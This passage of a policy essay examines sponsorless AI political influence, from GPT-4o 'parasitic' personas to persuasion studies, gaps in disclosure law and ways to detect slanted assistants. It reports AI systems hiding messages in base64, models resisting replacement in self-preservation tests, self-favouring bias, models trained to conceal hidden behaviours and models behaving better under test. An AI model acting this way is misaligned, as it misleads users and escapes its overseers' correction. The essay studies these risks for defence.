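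The activity dropped noticeably in August, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The drop and the concentration of cases among GPT-4o users are some evidence that the model contributed. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused the rise in activity, because the rise followed it closely. The other possible cause, a feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, arrived on 10 April, after the rise had begun.

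Replying to readers, Lopez said the collection held 115 recorded cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The guess is not based on sampling. Lopez looked for people who posted about their chatbots, so the collection leaves out those who had similar conversations but did not post about them. It is also unclear how often a persona led to a project. The report calls this very consistent, but *Parasitic AI*, a version from the nonprofit CivAI, puts it at about 30% of cases.

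Lopez's lack of complete transcripts matters more than the count, because with so few it is hard to tell whether the persona or the person first suggested a project. People who used a seed had asked for a persona like this, and the rest may have encouraged the mystical talk because they enjoyed it.

Several readers offered innocent explanations. One argued that users who believe a persona is conscious and in trouble will naturally try to help it. Another compared the chatbot to a convex mirror that enlarges ideas its user already has. Lopez accepted that many users meant well, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance.

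In the most suggestive episode, two personas began writing to each other in base64, an encoding that a person cannot read without converting it. Lopez decoded the messages and presumed that the users passing them on no longer knew what they contained. The switch to base64 looks like an attempt to escape notice. It is also what one would expect from language models continuing a story about two AIs that talk in secret, since their training data includes many such stories.

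Lopez distinguishes parasites that have stumbled into a pattern that happens to spread from those that act deliberately, and thinks the pattern is probably mostly of the first kind. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to the report, adds that the pattern of text is what spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Text that moves people to repost it will become common even if no persona intends it to. A persona could therefore be sincere and harmless in everything it said while the pattern behind it did damage, so an investigator would learn little about why the text was spreading by asking personas about their intentions.

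The reply also suggests a way to get evidence. If companies begin to filter this material and it changes to get past the filters, researchers could later judge whether the changes seem to come from reasoning or only from selection. Selection should leave many failed variants, whereas a system that had figured out how the filter worked should need fewer attempts.

Lopez also wrote that GPT-4o had "inspired a successful campaign" for its own return, and that he or she was no longer sure this had been luck. The report's only evidence that it wasn't luck is that the campaign worked and GPT-4o benefited. Analysts make the same mistake when they blame a government for every campaign that benefits it.

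### How far chatbots can move opinions

People who post on behalf of a persona have usually spent many hours with a chatbot. An AI system could reach many more people through short, ordinary conversations, if those conversations changed what people thought.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how language models change political opinions. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to take part in three experiments. Most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the effect was the difference between their average final rating and that of a control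 group that had no persuasive conversation.

The best-known commercial models moved people by about 9 to 12 points. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found much less persistence. The effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up, about 15% of its original size.

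Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average. An assistant could therefore make the same argument to everyone, without collecting anything about its users, and lose very little persuasiveness. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence helped more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Training can also change a model's persuasiveness a good deal. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, and are thought to be the same size, were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison. A developer could plausibly release a more persuasive model without trying to make one.

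Legislators mostly hear from people who act on their opinions, so a study of behaviour may be more relevant than a study of opinions alone. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their own name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

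Most of that increase came from people who already supported the cause. The conversations that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An assistant could therefore get people to act while barely changing their beliefs, and its influence might hardly show in opinion polls.

All these experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary assistant would sway people, because the researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to keep talking. None tested an assistant that leans slightly one way while answering a question about something else.

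### A slight lean in millions of private conversations

Suppose a bill would make companies retire old AI models after a fixed period, and a popular assistant describes its costs a little more vividly than its benefits. Nobody at the developer intended this slant, and the assistant never tells anyone to write to a legislator.

If ten million Americans ask about the bill, and the lean causes one in a thousand to write to their representative who otherwise would not have, the House receives 10,000 extra letters, or about 23 for each of its 435 members. These figures are invented but modest. An increase of one in a thousand is less than a hundredth of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured on petitions, though a letter takes more effort than a signature.

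The usual methods would do badly here:

- **False-identity rules:** The writers are real and the assistant says it is an AI, so nobody has broken a rule like Meta's.
- **Coordination detection:** Letters that the assistant drafted may look alike, but so may letters from unconnected people who used it to fix their grammar.
- **Infrastructure tracing:** Every trail ends at a different citizen.
- **Sponsor analysis:** Asking who benefits would point to the developer, which ordered nothing.

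The letters would be the same whether the bias came from a goal, a habit or a coincidence. Researchers could learn more by testing the assistant for bias, which does not require knowing who wrote the letters.

### Why disclosure laws would not expose it

Many countries require people to disclose that they are trying to influence politics on someone else's behalf. Four of the main laws depend on a relationship with a person, company or government, and each has its own name for that party.

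| Law | Who must be behind the activity | What connects them to it |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act (1938) | A "foreign principal": a foreign government, party, company or other person abroad | An order, a request, direction or control, including through an intermediary |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act (1995) | A "client" | Employing or retaining someone, for compensation, to lobby |
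| EU regulation on political advertising (2024) | A "sponsor" | A political advert that someone prepares or publishes at the sponsor's request or on its behalf |
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (2025) | A "foreign power", such as a government or ruling party | An arrangement in which the foreign power directs political activity |

An AI system cannot itself be a person under the American foreign agents law, which defines a person as an individual or an organisation, or a sponsor under the EU regulation, which defines a sponsor as a natural or legal person. A lawyer would therefore look instead to the company that made the system.

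If that company were American, it would not normally be a foreign principal. A foreign developer could be one, since the law covers foreign companies as well as governments. But the letter writers would have to register only if they had acted at its request or under its direction, and the developer in the example requested nothing. The British scheme covers fewer foreign entities, because an ordinary foreign company is not a foreign power.

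Under the lobbying law, the letter writers have no client because nobody has employed or retained them. The law also does not require organisations to report money they spend encouraging the public to contact legislators, so even a company that deliberately ran such a campaign could leave its cost out of its lobbying reports.

The EU regulation comes closest to covering this case, because it applies to messages about laws as well as elections. A message that does not come from a political actor counts as political advertising only if it is both liable and designed to influence the outcome. An unintended slant might well be liable to influence a vote, but it would be hard to call it designed to do so. The regulation also exempts political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so it would not cover the letters themselves.

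Laws about bots would not help either. California and several other states require the operators of certain automated accounts to label them as automated, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*. But the assistant already identifies itself as an AI, and the people who write the letters are not bots. These laws also may not last, because in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

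These four disclosure laws apply even less to the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The laws cover attempts to influence governments, public policy or elections, and the campaign mainly targeted a company's decision about its own product.

### Where a developer or deployer might still be caught

A slant in an assistant's answers has a sponsor if somebody wrote it into the assistant. The sponsor might be the developer or a deployer, which is a company that builds a service on another company's model and gives the model its own instructions. An instruction to play down the benefits of the bill, for example, would be an order from the sponsor.

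If a foreign government had asked an American developer to add the lean, the developer might have to register as a foreign agent. A company that added the lean to sway a European law might count as a sponsor under the EU regulation, which covers in-house campaigns. But regulators would first have to accept that a private conversation can be a political advert, which is far from obvious.

The case is less clear when a developer discovers an accidental lean and leaves it alone because it is convenient. The company still has not ordered the influence, but it is now choosing to let it continue. Consumer law may then be more useful than disclosure law. In the United States, a company that advertised its assistant as politically neutral while knowing it was not could face a claim for deceptive marketing.

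Some European rules apply to effects and do not require a sponsor. According to The Regulatory Review, the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess each year how their services could contribute to harms such as information manipulation, and give approved researchers access to data. An AI assistant's provider would have these duties only if the service fell under the Act and regulators had designated it as large enough. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of distorting people's decisions. That wording might cover an unintended result, but the ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a slightly one-sided summary of a bill would probably not be banned.

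### Free speech and a hidden common origin

One can object that there is nothing here to detect. An assistant gave people an argument, they found it convincing, and they told their representatives what they thought. Newspapers, churches and trade unions also persuade large numbers of people to write to their representatives, and nobody calls those letters fake. A government investigation into why citizens hold their opinions would also be dangerous. In the United States, the First Amendment protects even anonymous political speech, so people who sign their own names to a lawful opinion have a very strong claim to be left alone.

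The letter writers have done nothing wrong, and a legislator should answer their arguments on the merits. But legislators also treat the number of letters as evidence of what the public thinks, and that evidence is weaker when many of the opinions have a common source.

Large numbers are informative because individual errors tend to cancel out. If *n* people chosen at random each answer a yes-or-no question independently, and a share *p* of them say yes, the typical error in that share is

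√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

In a random sample of 10,000 people from an evenly divided population, the standard error is half a percentage point, and in a sample of a million it is a twentieth of a point. If everyone has used the same assistant and it has moved the share saying yes by two points, asking more people does not reduce that shift. People who write letters are not a random sample, so a legislator's mail has other problems too, but the assistant's influence would distort even a perfect opinion poll.

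A newspaper can distort opinion in the same way, but people can discover its slant by reading it. Rivals can reply to its editorials, and readers who dislike it can buy a different paper. No outsider can read millions of private conversations with an AI. Users know they are talking to an AI, but a user who sees one mildly slanted answer has no way of knowing that the AI has been nudging millions of others in the same direction, and their representatives don't know it either.

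The comparison with open argument also assumes that the argument is honest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that making models more persuasive also led them to make more inaccurate claims. In a private conversation, there is usually nobody else to correct a false claim.

This reply justifies examining the assistant, but not investigating the people who used it or discarding their letters. A legislator who learned about the assistant's lean could compare its users' opinions with those of similar people who don't use it, and would still owe every letter writer an answer.

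## Ways to detect influence without looking for a sponsor

Some evidence of influence exists whether or not a campaign has a sponsor. Model providers can search their own records, and auditors can question a model directly. Platforms can check whether an account belongs to a person or an agent, and regulators and public institutions can watch for unusual effects.

### What model providers can see

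A model provider's software searches prompts and replies for signs of misuse, investigators follow up, and the provider bans accounts and passes leads to other companies. This can catch an operation earlier than social media companies do, since they usually see it once its posts are circulating. In the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, Anthropic saw people choosing targets, inventing personas and even drafting employment contracts for propagandists.

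In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request made-up news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. A customer in Kenya asked for sets of exactly 50 posts that would look like spontaneous public comment. In an operation that Anthropic tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, Claude read the same mission from a file in hundreds of sessions.

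Anthropic found seven of the nine operations through its own detection and investigations, and the other two through outside tips. Most of the content drew little or no real engagement, and Anthropic stopped several operations before they had built an audience. This is good evidence that providers can catch some campaigns early. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so readers can't tell from them how many operations it missed or how many innocent customers its software flagged. Anthropic also can't observe a campaign directly once it goes live.

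The warning signs in these cases came from what customers asked for. But an assistant given an ordinary request like "summarise this bill" might describe the bill's costs more vividly than its benefits, and the reply would pass any check for misuse. To find the slant, a provider would have to collect thousands of replies on the subject, score them and compare them with some standard of balance. Banning the customer would achieve nothing, because the fault is in the model.

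A provider can compare an agent's instructions with its actions, since both are in the log. One mismatch would be an agent that was told to fix bugs but starts drafting an attack on a maintainer. This check might have flagged MJ Rathbun's post before anyone complained. It would also flag many unexpected but harmless actions, because people give agents vague instructions to avoid spelling out every step.

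Logs are poor data for measuring a model's slant in ordinary conversations. People who ask about a bill often have an opinion already, and a model that adapts to its users will give slanted answers to slanted questions, so the provider would struggle to separate the model's own slant from its users'.

Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Software has to scan private conversations, and investigators have to read some of those it flags, including work by novelists and campaign staff that happens to resemble propaganda. A search for slant might intrude less, since the provider could keep only a topic and a score for each reply. But the provider has a conflict of interest in searching for slant that it doesn't have in searching for malicious customers, because it could be embarrassed to find that its model favours the company.

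None of this monitoring covers an open-weight model running on an operator's own computer. In most of the agent campaigns that officials described in September 2026, the operators had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts, according to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*.

### Asking a model matched questions

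Auditors can get cleaner data by writing the questions themselves. They prepare two versions of each question that differ only in whether the model or its developer has something to gain, ask both many times, and compare the answers. If that difference should not matter but consistently shifts the answers in one direction, the model is biased in that direction.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran several tests of this kind on leading models. In one, an imaginary user has an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of better-paid but duller work at another. The user asks only for research papers, with short summaries, on whether interesting work matters most. The researchers rotated Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the current and prospective employers, which should not affect the research findings. A separate AI model scored each summary from 0 (supported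 staying) to 100 (supported leaving).

All the Anthropic models in the test made the research sound more favourable to leaving when Anthropic was making the offer than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Claude Fable 5 cited one paper, which argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. Its summaries of that paper also differed, with average scores of 60 and 53 respectively.

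The paper is real and relevant, so a user who read only one answer would have no reason to suspect anything. Most models mentioned a possible bias in under 1% of their answers, but Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

These results are a poor basis for ranking companies. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they expect the tests to make those models look worse than others. A model with no measured bias may have no preference between the companies, or it may have one and keep it out of its answers. The test also doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic wanted the lean. An auditor can report the lean without knowing that, but would need the company's training records to decide whether the lean had a sponsor.

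Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models resist being replaced. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a new system beats the current one by an average of up to five percentage points on standard tests. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the new one. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but switching when it played the new one.

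The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A model that chose a side at random each time would score 25%, but it would also argue against its assigned side in both roles 25% of the time, which the researchers found was extremely rare. Random inconsistency therefore doesn't explain the high rates.

Role-playing might explain these results. A model told "you are the system facing replacement" may argue that system's case because the instructions seem to call for it, and Migliarini and colleagues say they measured choices, not motives. A low rate of resisting replacement is also hard to interpret. When the researchers gave models their real names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores, which looks more like deference than good judgement.

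A model's bias on one subject does not imply bias on others. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that when recommending an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude 92% of the time, while other companies' models named it 15% of the time. But models did not favour their makers' other products, and Google's models recommended Chrome less often than its rivals' models did.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which models chose between human-written and AI-written texts. The models preferred AI writing but did not favour text from their own company's models, although the data had a 97% chance of revealing a preference of five percentage points. The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and says readers should take that into account.

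A bias that every model shares is harder to find, because comparing the models won't reveal it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) instead compared models' salary estimates with American pay records. They asked 11 models to estimate salaries, then changed only the job title to one that mentioned AI. The estimates rose by about 10%, while the real gap between the matched jobs was 2.7%. In a broader comparison of AI and other jobs, all 11 models' estimates were more generous for the AI jobs. If many people ask different assistants whether to study or invest in AI, a shared bias could push them the same way even if the assistants never communicate.

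### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model's answers favour its developer 50% of the time when the developer has nothing at stake and 52% of the time when it has something at stake. A single favourable answer is only 1.04 times as likely with this lean as without it (0.52 ÷ 0.50), so it is very weak evidence of the lean. But if ten million people ask, the lean produces 200,000 extra favourable answers.

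*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to work out the number of questions needed to compare two models. A simplified formula for matched questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s ÷ d²

Here *n* is the number of question pairs, *d* is the size of the lean, and *s* is the share of pairs in which the two answers favour different sides. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a lean of that size. If the lean is two percentage points and the answers favour different sides in half of the pairs, *n* is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or 9,800.

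| Size of the lean | Pairs needed if half of the pairs differ | Pairs needed if a tenth differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,568 | 314 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| 1 percentage point | 39,200 | 7,840 |

No ordinary user will ask 9,800 pairs of questions, but an auditor can do it with a script. Closely matching the two questions in each pair reduces the work, because their answers then mostly agree and leave less noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. The pairs also have to differ from one another, because asking one question 9,800 times would measure the lean on that question and reveal little about the rest.

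Auditors often overestimate their precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one 24% to 43% of the time. Auditors can check for this by running the test on two batches of answers from the same model to the same questions. Any difference between the batches is due to chance, so a test that keeps reporting a significant difference is faulty.

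Testing many subjects also creates false alarms. An auditor who checks 200 subjects for a lean will flag about ten by chance, even with correct standard errors. The auditor should retest every subject flagged, using new questions, before accusing anyone.

### Searching for an unknown bias

Matched questions work only if the auditor has guessed what the model might favour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator could find a bias without being told what to look for. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The behaviours included subtle self-promotion, scepticism about specific laws on AI, and a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

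The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of plain text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. For the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22.2%.

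In one of the easier groups, the investigator found the scepticism about AI laws in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. Another tool altered the models' internal workings to make them more honest, but the models then often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads.

A real audit would be harder to score, because nobody would know which of ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow, deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely during training, but a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better. For now, an audit that finds nothing is modest evidence that a model has no hidden lean, while a large lean that other auditors can reproduce is strong evidence that it has one.

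Audits barely intrude on the public's privacy, because the users in them are imaginary, but they can miss what happens to real users. In another test, Betley and colleagues found that the standing instructions Anthropic gives Claude on its own website often greatly reduced bias. An auditor who tests the model without these instructions could find a bias that most of the website's users never encounter, or miss one that a deployer's instructions introduce. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Testing one model at a time will not reveal influence that emerges only when thousands of agents interact.

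### Proving who or what holds an account

Platforms could require every account to show whether a person or an agent runs it. This is attractive because recognising AI from its writing has become unreliable. Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) describes a network of more than 1,000 automated accounts promoting cryptocurrency scams, which researchers found on X in 2023. The accounts occasionally posted ChatGPT's refusals, such as an apology for being unable to break OpenAI's rules, which revealed that they were automated. The researchers' own bot detector could not tell the accounts from people.

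If an agent carried a verifiable identifier, platforms could label its posts and contact its operator when something goes wrong. An agent that has escaped its operator's control doesn't have to present one, so platforms would also need a way for people to prove that they are human.

A personhood credential is meant to do this without revealing the person's name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, then grants one. The applicant's phone stores the credential and can later prove to a website that it holds a valid one without revealing which. In the stronger designs, the website also receives a code unique to that person on that site. The website can then spot someone opening a second account, but two websites cannot compare codes to track a person.

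A rule of one account per credential would have seriously hindered IntelEye, which bought about 10,000 accounts, but it would be less of an obstacle to an operation that pays real people to post. In their paper on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of origin among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but say that proof of being human is "no panacea".

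Checking that each account belongs to a real person is difficult because millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. One proposal is to let verified people post anonymously, repeat the check from time to time to limit hijacking, and perhaps charge a small subscription fee. Even then, a check that wrongly rejected 1% of ten million genuine users would lock out 100,000 people.

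Neither measure would flag a real person whom a model has persuaded. Someone who reads an assistant's slanted summary and writes to a legislator holds a valid credential. The assistant may be perfectly labeled, but its label won't appear on the letter, which goes out under the writer's name. Credentials could even make the letters look like better evidence of public opinion than they are. They would prove that 10,000 letters came from 10,000 people, which a legislator could mistake for proof that those people had made up their minds independently.

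### Watching for effects

An investigator could also start with a change in public debate and trace its causes. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the largest platforms a reason to do this, because it requires them to assess and reduce the risk of harmful effects, whoever causes them. A platform can use its own data to see what spreads and how its recommendations contribute, then change those recommendations or limit automated accounts.

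The duty suits sponsorless influence better than the way platforms carry it out does. Mako (2026), in *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, argues that Europe's rules in practice focus on platforms' compliance and individual pieces of content, and miss coordinated activity by networks of agents. The European Centre for Democratic Resilience has improved information sharing between countries, but Mako says it lacks the technical capacity and the mandate for sustained testing against such networks.

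No single platform would see all of an effect that began in private chats and ended in legislators' mail. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form. It would use narrowly defined data that protects privacy, and give approved researchers a secure place to analyse it. Journalists, whistleblowers and civil society groups would add evidence that the technical data misses. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish its findings, leaving any penalties to national regulators.

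An observatory of this kind could record that investigators had looked for a sponsor and found none, which takedown reports rarely make clear. It would need data that outsiders mostly lack. The researcher writing in Salon says academics no longer have the access to platforms needed to detect this kind of manipulation. Governments could misuse the observatory's findings to discredit a genuine protest movement, so it would have to publish its evidence along with its verdicts.

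The hardest part is showing that a campaign changed anything. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, cautions that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. For example, Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Russian troll farm's 2016 Twitter campaign showing that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, so it may not have failed entirely.

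Researchers can measure some effects without asking what people believe. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University researchers describe how they followed invented stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread by a Russian campaign, through social media and into Google searches. Searches show what people are curious about even if nobody's opinion changes. This method works well for an invented story, because nobody would search for it if the campaign had not made it up, but not for a slightly one-sided summary of a real bill, which people might search for anyway.

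The 23 extra letters per representative in the slanted assistant example would also be hard to notice among a legislator's usual mail. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting influence if a company released a new version of its assistant to a random half of its users first. They could then compare the two groups' opinions, and any lasting difference would probably come from the new version. They would need the company's cooperation and the users' consent, and the effect might still be too small to find.

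### Asking where submissions come from

Parliaments, regulators and international bodies could ask how people came to write the testimony and public comments they submit. In Anthropic's Emirati case, the operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, on condition that neither mentioned the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of this case it says it could not confirm whether any reached its intended audience.

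An institution could ask submitters who wrote their submission, who paid for the work, and whether an AI system suggested sending it. Someone hiding a sponsor might lie, but someone persuaded by an AI assistant would have little reason to, so these questions might work better for detecting sponsorless influence than sponsored influence.

The institution could question a random sample of the writers. Suppose it receives 10,000 letters and contacts 200 of the writers at random, and 60 say that an assistant suggested that they write. The share among all 10,000 is probably between about 24% and 36%, if most of those contacted reply. Officials could take this estimate into account when judging how widespread an opinion is.

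The survey would miss people who had forgotten the suggestion, and it could not reveal a slant that the writers had never noticed. The slanted assistant in the example never told anyone to write, so the writers could truthfully answer no. Answering should also be voluntary. If officials treated a yes as a reason to ignore a letter, they would penalise people for being honest, including those who had used an assistant only because they find formal writing difficult.

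The four approaches do best in different cases, and the degree of human involvement affects each of them differently.

| Approach | A person ordered the influence | A person ran the agent but did not order the influence | No person ran the system, or none could have known what it was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by model providers | Good when the customer uses a hosted model and the requests look suspicious | Possible if the provider compares an agent's actions with its instructions | Weak, because each provider sees only part of the activity and nothing from privately run open-weight models |
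| Testing models | Useful if someone built the bias into the model, but not for a campaign that relies on instructions alone | Can estimate how often copies of the agent would act this way unprompted | Best for a lean that many copies share, but likely to miss effects that arise only when agents interact |
| Identity measures | Make fake accounts more expensive, but do not stop paid freelancers | Lead to the operator if the agent carries an identifier | Can block agents with no valid identifier, but not people whom a model has persuaded |
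| Watching for effects | Can show that a story is spreading, but not who ordered it | Can reveal harm that the operator has not noticed | May be the first sign of a combined effect, but the cause is hard to prove |
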